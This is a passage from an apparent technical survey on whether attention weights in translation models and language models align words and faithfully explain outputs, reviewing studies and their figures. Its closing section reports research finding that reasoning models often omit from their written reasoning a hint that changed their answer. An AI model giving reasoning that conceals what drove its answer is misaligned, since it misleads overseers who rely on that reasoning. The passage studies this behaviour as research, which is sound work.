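| Zenkel and colleagues, 2019 | no | 21.2 | 10.0 | 27.6 |
| Garg and colleagues, whole translation | no | 20.2 | 7.7 | 26.0 |
| Zenkel and colleagues, 2020 | no | 16.3 | 5.0 | 23.4 |
| Garg and colleagues, GIZA++ links | yes | 16.0 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| GIZA++ | – | 18.7 | 5.5 | 26.5 |

The 2020 system beats GIZA++ on all three pairs, and Zenkel and colleagues describe it as the first neural aligner to do so consistently without using GIZA++'s output. The French margin is only half a point on 447 sentences, so I would not rely on it. They chose the strength of the neighbour penalty using the German–English data, so the Romanian result is the cleanest evidence. Much of the lead comes from recall. For German–English, GIZA++ has 95% precision and 71% recall, while the neural aligner has 93% and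 76%. Someone who would rather leave a word unformatted than format the wrong one could still reasonably choose GIZA++.

Very little of this accuracy comes from a translation model's plain attention. To reduce the error rate from the 2019 average of 50.9 to 16.3, Zenkel and colleagues added a layer that has to use the source, optimisation towards the known translation, a preference for neighbouring links, a joint search over both directions, and a second round of training with the whole translation as input. Chen and colleagues' shifted reading matched GIZA++ for German and French without any extra training. The full 2020 system needs the finished translation, so it suits formatting but not terminology, which has to be handled with the weights available while the model is still generating the translation.

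### Alignment without cross-attention

Many current translation systems are large language models, which have a decoder but no encoder. The source sentence is part of the prompt, and the model attends to the prompt and to its own earlier output in the same way, so no row of attention weights covers the source sentence alone.

One alternative to attention is *TransAlign* (2025), which aligns words using only the encoder of a multilingual translation model. It encodes the source sentence and the translation separately, then compares every source vector with every target vector by a dot product. Like GIZA++, it needs the finished translation.

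Averaging a language model's attention across layers looks unpromising as a way to align words. *Salute the Classic* (2024) plots attention averaged over the 32 layers of a language model trained for translation, for the sentence *Heute gehe ich in den Park*. For nearly every piece of the English translation, the highest weight falls on the same German word, *in*. But the plot covers only one sentence, and averaging layers also spoiled the alignments of ordinary Transformers, so individual heads could still align well.

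Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, looked for such heads and found them in every language model they studied. A token is a unit of text, a word or part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. The heads are a small fraction of the total, and largely the same ones serve different language pairs. To find them, the researchers scored each head $h$ by how often its highest weight falls on the right source token:

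$$\mathrm{TS}_h = \frac{g_h}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of target tokens that have a source counterpart, and $g_h$ is the number of those for which the head's highest weight is on that counterpart. This match score for a single head is called the Translation Score. According to a third-party summary of *Token Alignment Heads*, the reference links came from the language model GPT-4o, and a head counted as an alignment head if its score was above 0.1.

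### Eight heads in a simultaneous translator

Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, use such heads in a system that translates English speech into German, Italian and Chinese while the speaker is still talking. A speech recogniser keeps extending an English transcript, and Google's language model Gemma-4 drafts up to 16 tokens of translation at a time. The model may translate words that the speaker has not finished, or guess at them, so the system uses the heads to decide how much of each draft to release.

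Suppose the transcript contains *I have a dentist's appointment tomorrow*, but the system treats only the words up to *dentist's* as safe. Gemma drafts *Ich habe morgen einen Zahnarzttermin*. The highest weights for *Ich* and *habe* are on early English words, so the system accepts both. The highest weight for *morgen* is on *tomorrow*, beyond the safe part, so the system stops there, releases *Ich habe* and drafts the rest again when more speech arrives.

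To choose the heads, Fuxa and Macháček had another language model, GPT-5-mini, align the words of some parallel text. They computed the Translation Score for all 336 heads of Gemma and kept the eight that scored highest for each language pair. The scores below are percentages.

| | Best eight heads | All 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 90.4 | 68.5 |
| English–Chinese | 93.5 | 65.8 |
| English–Italian | 91.9 | 67.4 |

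These scores are not comparable with Koehn and Knowles's match scores for recurrent models. The models and texts differ, and GPT-5-mini produced the only reference links that Fuxa and Macháček describe. They report no check of those links against human annotators.

A high score indicates where attention peaks within the source sentence, but little about how much attention the source receives. On 78 test prompts, the average attention weight from the drafted words was 9% on source words that were safe to use, 8% on source words that were not, 81% on the rest of the prompt, such as the instructions and the translation so far, and 2% on the draft itself. In cross-attention, all the weight goes to the source by construction. Among the words the system accepted, the share on unsafe source words fell from 8% to 1%, as the rule is designed to ensure.

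The task also tolerates more error than word alignment. The system only has to determine whether the attention peak lies before or after a boundary, and it smooths the weights over seven source positions before it looks for the peak, so a link that is wrong by one word usually doesn't change the result. On English–German, the system translated about as well with all 336 heads as with eight, scoring 0.885 against 0.879 on XCOMET-XL, an automatic quality metric. The eight heads were 22 points more accurate at alignment, which mainly reduced delay, by about 0.1 seconds, or 0.18 seconds counting computing time, and did not measurably improve quality.

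Fuxa and Macháček also need an aligner. GPT-5-mini aligns the words once, in advance, and the heads would have to be selected again for a different translation model.

### Removing the heads

Fuxa and Macháček did not test whether Gemma needs its eight heads to translate, but Liu and colleagues ran such a test on their own models. Removing the alignment heads made translation sharply worse, while removing randomly chosen other heads had little effect. According to the third-party summary, the largest loss was more than 17 BLEU points, and the model then copied the English source word for word.

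The model can copy a sentence in order, so it must still be finding the next source word, presumably with other heads. It seems to have lost the step from an English word to its translation, so "alignment" may be too narrow a name for what these heads do. The random control is also fairly weak, since many heads in a language model matter little for any given task. Heads that read the source sentence without tracking individual words would make a fairer comparison.

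Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, used nearly the same score for a different task. Their models had to find a fact in a long text in one language and state it in another, and a head scored when its highest weight fell on the source word that matched the output. The researchers then disabled the top 25 heads and tested the models on questions in a single language. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on a multiple-choice reasoning test fell from 29.3% to 8.6%, compared with 25.5% after disabling 25 random heads, so the top heads do more than match words across languages. Liu and colleagues found that removing the heads they identified hurt translation disproportionately and had mixed effects on other tasks. How specialised such heads are may therefore depend on the task used to pick them.

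Patel and colleagues also checked their automatic aligner, another language model, against human annotation of 1,644 Chinese subwords. Its precision was 0.67 and its recall was 0.89, so about a third of its links were wrong according to the human annotation. A second aligner picked largely the same heads, which suggests that heads can be ranked reliably even with quite noisy labels. However, an accuracy of 90% against such noisy labels would be less meaningful.

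*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a small set of attention heads whose removal harms translation, then sorts them by where they attend. Some concentrate on source words, while others attend to cues such as the name of the target language or a colon, or spread their weight evenly over the context. So only some of the heads that translation depends on resemble word aligners.

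Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, also chose heads by their effect. They gave a model a prompt whose sample translations were unrelated sentences in the right language, which ruins its next prediction. Then they restored the output of one head at a time from an intact prompt and measured how far the correct word's probability recovered. Fewer than 1% of heads mattered much. Disabling about 1% of heads, chosen this way, damaged translation far more than disabling random heads did. Their list for a small Qwen model did not include the alignment heads that Liu and colleagues had found in it.

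They attribute this to the different aims of the two methods, and a detail of their own method supports this explanation. They restore the head's average output over many prompts. An average can carry the message "translate this into French", but not the identity of the particular source word that comes next, which is what an alignment head would supply. The absence of alignment heads from their list is therefore weak evidence that translation does not need them.

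### What agreement with an aligner proves

A head that picks the right source word nine times out of ten is not doing so by chance, even if it was chosen as the best of 336. Selecting such a head by agreement shows that the model computes word correspondences somewhere and that a program can extract them, which is all that a simultaneous translator or a formatting tool needs. Passing a cut-off of 0.1 is much weaker evidence. In a sentence of 20 source tokens, a head whose peak landed at random would pick the right one 5% of the time, and a head whose peak merely moved along the diagonal could well pass 10% between languages with similar word order.

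The score also leaves out what the head does with the word it finds. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* makes the same objection to similar attention-based scores for heads that retrieve facts from long texts. It instead scores each head by how strongly its output pushes the model towards the answer. Removing the heads this method ranked highest ruined performance sooner than removing those picked by attention-based scores. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison for translation.

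Removal tests fill part of that gap by showing that a model depends on certain heads. But disabling a head removes everything it contributes, so these tests can't show whether the model depends on the head's alignment in particular. A more precise test would leave the head in place and move its weight from one source word to another, say from *tomorrow* to *appointment*. If the model then wrote *Termin* where it would otherwise have written *morgen*, the translation would depend on the alignment itself.

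## Whether the weights explain the translation

Almost all the scores so far measure whether a head's weights fall where a person would draw links, not what the weights do in the model. Heatmaps make it easy to confuse the two. Stahlberg's (2019) survey of the field, *Neural Machine Translation*, includes one for *history is a great teacher* and its German translation. It gives a typical explanation, that the weights capture relationships between words, such as *is* and *ist*, and that *is* gets a high weight because the system has learned that it is relevant for generating *ist*. Anyone who knows both languages can check that the words correspond, but checking the claim about the system requires changing something, such as the weight, and running the model again.

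### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers who study explanations of neural networks call the two properties plausibility and faithfulness. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, describe plausibility as how well an explanation agrees with human intuition, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the decision process that produced the output. AER measures agreement with human links, which is a form of plausibility.

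Faithfulness is harder to score because nobody can annotate the correct answer, so researchers usually test it by intervening. Two tests are common. In a comprehensiveness test, researchers remove the source words that the explanation highlights and check whether the model's confidence or translation suffers. In a sufficiency test, they keep only those words and check whether the output is preserved.

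Attention weights can match a word alignment without explaining the translation, and vice versa. For example, a model might translate *Damen und Herren* as *ladies and gentlemen* and, when it writes *gentlemen*, put 0.90 of its attention weight on *Herren*, the word an annotator would align it with. But if its training text contained *ladies and gentlemen* often enough, it might give *gentlemen* a probability of 0.97 wherever the weight fell. In that case, the weights would not explain why the model wrote that word.

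A model's encoder could store each German word in the state one position to its right. When translating *Ich habe morgen einen Zahnarzttermin*, such a model might put 0.90 of its weight on *einen* as it writes *tomorrow*, because the state there holds *morgen*. Every such link would count as an error against a word aligner's output. Yet if someone moved the weight to another position, even to *morgen*, the model would write a different word. The weights drive the output, but a reader who takes them as weights on words will misunderstand how. The German–English model whose weights all seemed to be off by one position may be a real case of this, but Koehn and Knowles did not change its weights to see whether the output changed.

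Studies still treat agreement with word alignments as evidence that attention weights explain the translation. Mishra (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation*, measures the explainability of three sizes of a translation model by the average attention weight on the word links that fast-align proposes, much like the probability mass score of Koehn and Knowles. More concentrated weights agreed better with fast-align, and the larger models had more concentrated weights and better translations. Mishra never changes a weight or an input, so the results don't show whether the translation depends on the weights.

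### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument about faithfulness started outside translation, mostly with recurrent models that read a text and give it a label, such as positive or negative for a film review. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) changed only the attention weights of trained models. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most a small amount, and they usually found some. They argued that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can be the reason for it.

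Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Removing the item with the highest weight affected the output more than removing a random one, but in most cases the label stayed the same either way. They then removed items in order of weight until the label changed. They often had to remove a large share of the items, and ordering them by gradients as well as weight typically changed the label sooner. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

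In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a trained model computes its weights together with everything else, so weights swapped in afterwards for a single text may be ones no trained model would produce. They added that a second explanation does not make the original one wrong. They proposed four tests. First, they retrained the models with all weights fixed at equal values. This worked as well as attention on some data sets, so those data sets cannot be used to test whether attention explains anything. Second, they trained the same model from several random starting values to see how much the weights vary by chance. Third, they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different weights, but could not move the weights as far from the originals as the text-by-text search had. Fourth, they gave the weights to a simpler model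 that read each word without its context. The original weights helped this model more than the weights trained to differ.

These results do not transfer directly to translation. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, point out that a classifier chooses from a few labels, while a translation model chooses from tens of thousands of words at every step. Its prediction is therefore less likely to stay the same by chance when the attention weights change. But the decoder also has the words it has already written, which may be almost enough to determine the next word.

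### Replacing the trained weights

Moradi and colleagues trained a German–English model on transcribed talks, with a bidirectional recurrent encoder and one of Luong's scoring functions. The model produced 139,465 output tokens when translating the test sentences. At each step, they replaced the attention weights and checked whether the model still preferred the same word. They changed one step at a time and kept the later steps as they were, so an altered word could not affect the rest of the sentence.

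Three replacements for the attention weights were meant to give a contradictory explanation, in which the highest weight no longer falls on the same source word. If a step has weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, a random shuffle could give 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. The uniform replacement gives each word 0.33, and removing the highest weight leaves 0, 0.67 and 0.33. Four other replacements were meant to show how sensitive the model is to changes in the weights.

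| Replacement | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 33% | 6% |
| Equal weights | 53% | 11% |
| Highest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| All weights zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the last encoder state | 20% | 2% |
| Only the highest weight, set to 1 | 71% | 83% |
| Highest weight kept, equal weights elsewhere | 86% | 86% |

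Function words, such as *the*, *of* and *is*, carry little meaning of their own. Counted together with punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker, they made up 68% of the output, so about 53% of all tokens stayed the same under at least one contradictory replacement of the attention weights. Moradi and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because a fuller search could find suitable weights for more words. They conclude that attention weights cannot reliably explain a model's decisions.

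Moradi and colleagues attribute the difference between function words and content words to the decoder, which relies more often on the translation so far for function words and on the source for content words. Some words stayed the same almost regardless of the weights. The model still wrote *'s* in 95% of cases, *be* in 91%, *of* in 87% and *the* in 82%. Among content words, it still wrote *bit* in 88%, *course* in 87%, *thing* in 79% and *world* in 67%. Several of these probably come from fixed phrases such as *a little bit* and *of course*, in which the earlier words nearly determine the last one.

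The end-of-sentence marker survived in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues attribute this to hidden units, found in an earlier study, that track the translation's length. So when a model stops too early and leaves part of the source untranslated, the attention heatmap probably won't show the cause.

For content words, the same table supports attention as an explanation more strongly than the conclusion suggests. Removing the highest weight, a test of comprehensiveness, changed 85% of content words. Keeping only the highest weight, a test of sufficiency, preserved 83%. So for most content words, the source position with the highest weight was both needed and nearly enough. For function words, the two figures were 48% and 71%. Unlike Serrano and Smith, Moradi and colleagues did not remove a random source position for comparison, but the results for content words strongly suggest that the weights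 affect the translation.

In the last row, flattening all but the highest weight left 86% of words unchanged, so the exact distribution of the smaller weights seldom affects which word the model outputs. This fits poorly with Ghader and Monz's claim that verbs need the weight on their subjects and objects, although Moradi and colleagues did not report verbs separately.

The test's results are hard to interpret partly because the encoder mixes information from neighbouring words. In the main example, the model translates *für alle verfügbar machen* and writes *accessible* for *verfügbar*. It still writes *accessible* when the highest weight moves to *alle*, and Moradi and colleagues present the two heatmaps as contradictory. But *alle* stands directly before *verfügbar*, and the backward half of the encoder has just read *verfügbar* when it reaches *alle*, so the encoder state for *alle* may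 also have given the decoder information about *verfügbar*. The heatmaps may therefore differ much less in the information the decoder receives than in the words they highlight.

The other limitation is that the test records only whether the top word stays the same. If the probability of *accessible* fell from 0.90 to 0.30 and no other word overtook it, the test would record no change, even though the weights had mattered a great deal.

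Setting all the weights to zero preserved 9% of function words, all of them commas. Moradi and colleagues infer that the decoder is very good at predicting commas without attention. However, the model wrote 8,582 commas in all, also about 9% of its function words, so nearly every comma must have survived. The same would happen if the decoder gave a comma the highest probability at every step when it received an empty context vector, which never occurred in training.

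### Training the weights to matter

If attention is only partly faithful, training might make it more so. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, turned their replacements into a measure of faithfulness. They perturb the weights that are crucial for a prediction, and consider the attention more faithful the more often the model's output changes.

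Moradi and colleagues then reward this behaviour during training. Counting changed words gives no gradient to train on, so their objective uses the divergence between probability distributions instead. They report that faithfulness rose without a loss of translation quality, and that translations improved in some cases, which they attribute to a regularising effect.

Training for faithfulness is a counterpart to supervised attention, which trains the weights to be plausible. Training for one property doesn't guarantee the other. A model trained to match GIZA++ links may still predict *gentlemen* from the words it has already produced, and a model trained to depend on its weights may place them one word away from the aligned word. Training for faithfulness is also weak evidence about ordinary models, because it changes how the model works so that the heatmap describes it better. The reward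 and the measure both rely on perturbed weights, so a higher score may partly reflect that the model has learned to react to such perturbations.

### Attention that skips the source

*Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences but Largely Explain Model Predictions* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) studied Transformers trained on German–English parliamentary text. The researchers considered cross-attention the part most worth explaining because earlier pruning experiments had found it the most critical kind of attention for translation, whereas fixed patterns could replace the encoder's self-attention without harming quality.

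In the best layer, many alignment errors came from target words that had their highest weight on the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop, which Ferrando and Costa-jussà call finalizing tokens. These target words were ordinary function and content words, words without a direct counterpart, and the last pieces of words that the tokeniser had split. They accounted for 60.6% of all alignment errors when each row of weights belonged to the word being written, and for 38.7% under the shifted reading, where a row belongs to the word just read.

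Their explanation rests on the skip connection, which adds the output of cross-attention to the decoder state:

$$\text{new state} = s_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(h_j),$$

leaving out a normalisation step. Kobayashi and colleagues had noted that the end-of-sentence marker has a short transformed vector, $f(h_j)$, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that its length is almost zero in every head. Weight on the marker therefore adds almost nothing. Suppose a head puts 0.90 on the marker, whose vector has length 0.05, and 0.10 on *Kollegen*, whose vector has length 2.0. The source contributes vectors of lengths 0.045 and 0.20. With 0.90 on *Kollegen*, that word alone would contribute 1.80. By shifting weight to the marker, the model turns the source down and lets the earlier target words decide.

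The pattern held across five models trained from different random starting values, with the marker playing this role in four and the full stop in the fifth. The encoder states at these positions also differed from all the others, and their cosine similarity to the states of ordinary words was consistently negative. Ferrando and Costa-jussà suspect that these states hold very little information about the sentence, but leave this for later work.

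To check which words depend on the translation so far, they measured how much each of the two inputs matters. The procedure for the source is as follows:

1. Add random noise to the embedding of every source word, with a standard deviation of 1% of the embedding's length.
2. Compute the probability of the target word $y_i$, with the earlier target words left intact.
3. Repeat this $N$ times and take the variance of the probabilities.

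In symbols, the contribution of the source is

$$C_S(y_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \hat{x}^{n}) - \bar{P}\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat{x}^{n}$ is the $n$-th noisy source sentence and $\bar{P}$ is the average probability. If three noisy copies give probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the contribution is 0.0067. If all three give 0.80, it is 0. The contribution of the earlier target words comes from the same calculation with noise on their embeddings instead.

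In the example, a speaker greets the Commissioner and the *ladies and gentlemen*, and the reference translation continues with *begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report*. The earlier target words contributed heavily to the prediction of *gentlemen*, and a gradient-based measure attributed this to *ladies*. The model relied on *begin* to predict *by*, and *thanking* strongly influenced *for*. The tokeniser split the name *Burtone* into *bur*, *t* and *one*. The model predicted the first piece almost entirely from the source, while the later pieces also depended on the piece before. The words that depended on the translation so far were also the ones with large weights on the finalizing tokens.

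This is a good account of why attention makes one kind of alignment error, and the near-zero vectors in five models are solid evidence that weight on the marker contributes little. The claim that the weights "largely explain" the predictions is more doubtful, because the measured contributions are shown for only one sentence. For the whole test set, Ferrando and Costa-jussà report how often words of each part of speech give more than half their weight to a finalizing token. They interpret the figures as showing that function words do so most.

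| Part of speech | Share of words with over half their weight on finalizing tokens |
|---|---|
| Adposition | 49.1% |
| Particle | 33.9% |
| Subordinating conjunction | 30.7% |
| Noun | 24.0% |
| Coordinating conjunction | 23.8% |
| Adverb | 17.3% |
| Pronoun | 14.0% |
| Verb | 12.4% |
| Determiner | 9.4% |
| Numeral | 6.8% |
| Auxiliary | 4.5% |

Adpositions, particles and conjunctions fit this reading. Determiners and auxiliaries are also function words, but they rank near the bottom, well below nouns. In the recurrent model of Moradi and colleagues, most changes to the attention weights did not change predictions of *the* and *is*. This suggests that the decoder often predicts such words from the English context. If Transformers do the same, their weights for these words fall on the source even though it hardly affects the prediction. The high figure for nouns may come partly from split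 words, whose last pieces also tend to attend to the finalizing tokens.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also did not move weight from the marker back to *Kollegen* to see whether *gentlemen* then depended more on the source. The noise measure captures only the effect of tiny changes, so a word that the model predicts with near certainty from either input alone will show small contributions from both.

Even if the account holds everywhere, it explains only how much of the source reaches the prediction, and only to someone who already knows that the marker's vector is empty. To anyone else, a dark heatmap cell at the end of the sentence suggests that the prediction relies heavily on the source, when it actually uses little of it.

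Their work also shows that making attention weights more plausible as alignments can make them explain less about the translation. When they masked the weights on the finalizing tokens before choosing the highest one, AER fell from 47.7 to 39.3 for the word being written and from 29.8 to 23.5 for the word just read. Also averaging the heads, with more weight on those with the largest gradients, lowered AER to 38.5 and 22.1, the latter close to GIZA++'s 21.0. Masking improves the alignments because the model still gives some weight to the right source word, but it also hides that the model was mostly ignoring that word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà raise a related objection to the shifted reading. Its links are better, but they concern a word the decoder has already received, so they explain less about why the model wrote the next one.

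### Changing one head at a time

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) intervened on Transformer attention weights in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. They studied four language models that translate a sentence with the preceding sentences as context. Some words need that context to be translated correctly. If English *it* refers to a cat in an earlier sentence, for example, German normally requires *sie*, because *Katze* is feminine. The test measures how often the model gives the correct pronoun a higher probability than any of the wrong alternatives.

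Maka and colleagues can set a single head's weight between two chosen words to any value without changing the scores of the other words. This lets them distinguish three things that a heatmap does not: whether the head attends to a word, whether the model relies on that attention, and whether more attention would help. Accuracy falls when the weight is reduced to 0.01 if the model relies on the attention, and rises when the weight is set to 0.99 if more would help.

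The weight a head put on a relevant word often did not match that head's effect on accuracy. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model EuroLLM, which chose the right German pronoun in 83.1% of cases, forcing one head to attend from the pronoun to the noun it refers to raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points. Other heads already put a lot of weight on a relevant word, yet accuracy did not change significantly at any setting of that weight from 0.01 to 0.99. Maka and colleagues suspect that when one head fails to supply the information, other heads supply it instead.

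One of these unresponsive heads links the German pronoun to the English pronoun, as an aligner would. Its lack of effect is less surprising than it looks, since *er*, *sie* and *es* can all translate *it*, and the test measures only whether the model prefers the one that fits the context. A second result is harder to explain. In a test on English auxiliaries, another head attends from a word that depends on context to the cue that determines it, and changing that attention weight made no significant difference either. A high weight on the right word is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on that weight, at least for a single head among hundreds.

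Redundancy between heads also complicates removal tests. If two heads each carry enough information to choose the right word, changing only one has no effect, so both look unimportant. Moradi's recurrent model had a single set of weights, so its results do not have this problem.

### Teaching a student with the weights

Interventions show whether a model uses its attention weights, but not whether another method would explain the model better. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared eight explanation methods by how much each helped a second model imitate the model being explained, on the premise that a good explanation should make a model's behaviour easier to predict.

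A trained translation model, the teacher, translated the source sentences. Each method produced a map of scores between source and target words for each translation. A student model of similar design then trained from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs, with the maps built into its attention. At test time, the student received a new source sentence and the map for the teacher's translation, and had to reproduce that translation. The table gives the BLEU score between the student's output and the teacher's when the maps are multiplied into the scores of the student's encoder.

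| Map given to the student | German–English | French–English | Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| Attention weights | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Value zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Gradients at the encoder's last layer | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Saliency | 66.6 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |

The attention weights here are averages over all layers and heads. Value zeroing sets one source word's value vector to zero in the attention step and measures how much the resulting state changes. Both methods outperformed the others in the table, which estimate importance from gradients, in all three language pairs. When the student had to reproduce human translations, it scored 2 to 4 BLEU points lower with random or diagonal maps than with no map, so the gains did not come from adding just any pattern.

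This test seems mainly to reward alignment, though Nourbakhsh and colleagues present it as a test of faithfulness. The map has one column for each word of the teacher's translation, so it shows how long the translation is and, if the map aligns well, which source word comes next. A student given the order in which the source words are translated can reproduce the teacher's output far more easily. The imaginary model that writes *gentlemen* out of habit would provide an excellent map, since its weight on *Herren* shows the student what to write. A faithful map would help the student less, because it would show that the source played little part.

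A result with a different teacher, mBART, supports the same conclusion. mBART's attention put high weight on the last source token for every target word. When the student had to reproduce human translations from German, adding mBART's attention maps slightly lowered its score under three of the four ways of combining them. With value zeroing maps, the student scored 51.4, against 26.1 without a map. If the last token's vector is nearly empty, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in their models, value zeroing gives that token a low score, while its high raw weight obscures the useful links.

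Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct each method's maps from the sentence pairs. The better it recovered the three highest-scoring source words per target word, the higher the student's BLEU tended to be (correlations of 0.88 to 0.97). They conclude that the student benefits from maps it can imitate. If so, the ranking may reflect how easily a Transformer can produce each kind of map, which would favour attention whether or not it is faithful.

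A further reason for doubt is that the maps helped in the encoder, where source words attend to each other, but rarely in cross-attention, where they would seem to belong. Replacing the student's cross-attention scores with the teacher's attention lowered BLEU by 10 points for German and 27 for Arabic when the student had to reproduce human translations. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that once the student writes an unexpected word, the fixed map no longer matches its translation and prevents it from recovering.

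*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi and colleagues, 2025) compares cross-attention weights with saliency maps in models that turn recorded speech into text. Developers often use these weights to estimate when each word was spoken. The weights agreed moderately to strongly with the saliency maps, especially after averaging over heads and layers, but captured only about half of the relevance that the maps assigned to the audio. Measured against the encoder's output, which leaves out the mixing inside the encoder, the share was still only 52 to 75%. Saliency is itself an estimate, so the gap is not entirely due to attention. Still, the mixing of neighbouring inputs that makes translation heatmaps hard to read also seems to make attention considerably less informative in speech models.

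### The same question about written reasoning

The same question arises for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since a chain of thought can also look right without showing what produced the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For both attention weights and written reasoning, reading the record is not enough, and someone has to change an input and see how the output changes. Both can also leave out an influence on the output. A cross-attention heatmap has no column for the words already written, though they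 can decide the next word. But a chain of thought gives reasons in words, which a reader may believe even when they are wrong, whereas attention weights are numbers that enter the calculation of every word by construction, so the difficulty is working out how much each one contributes.
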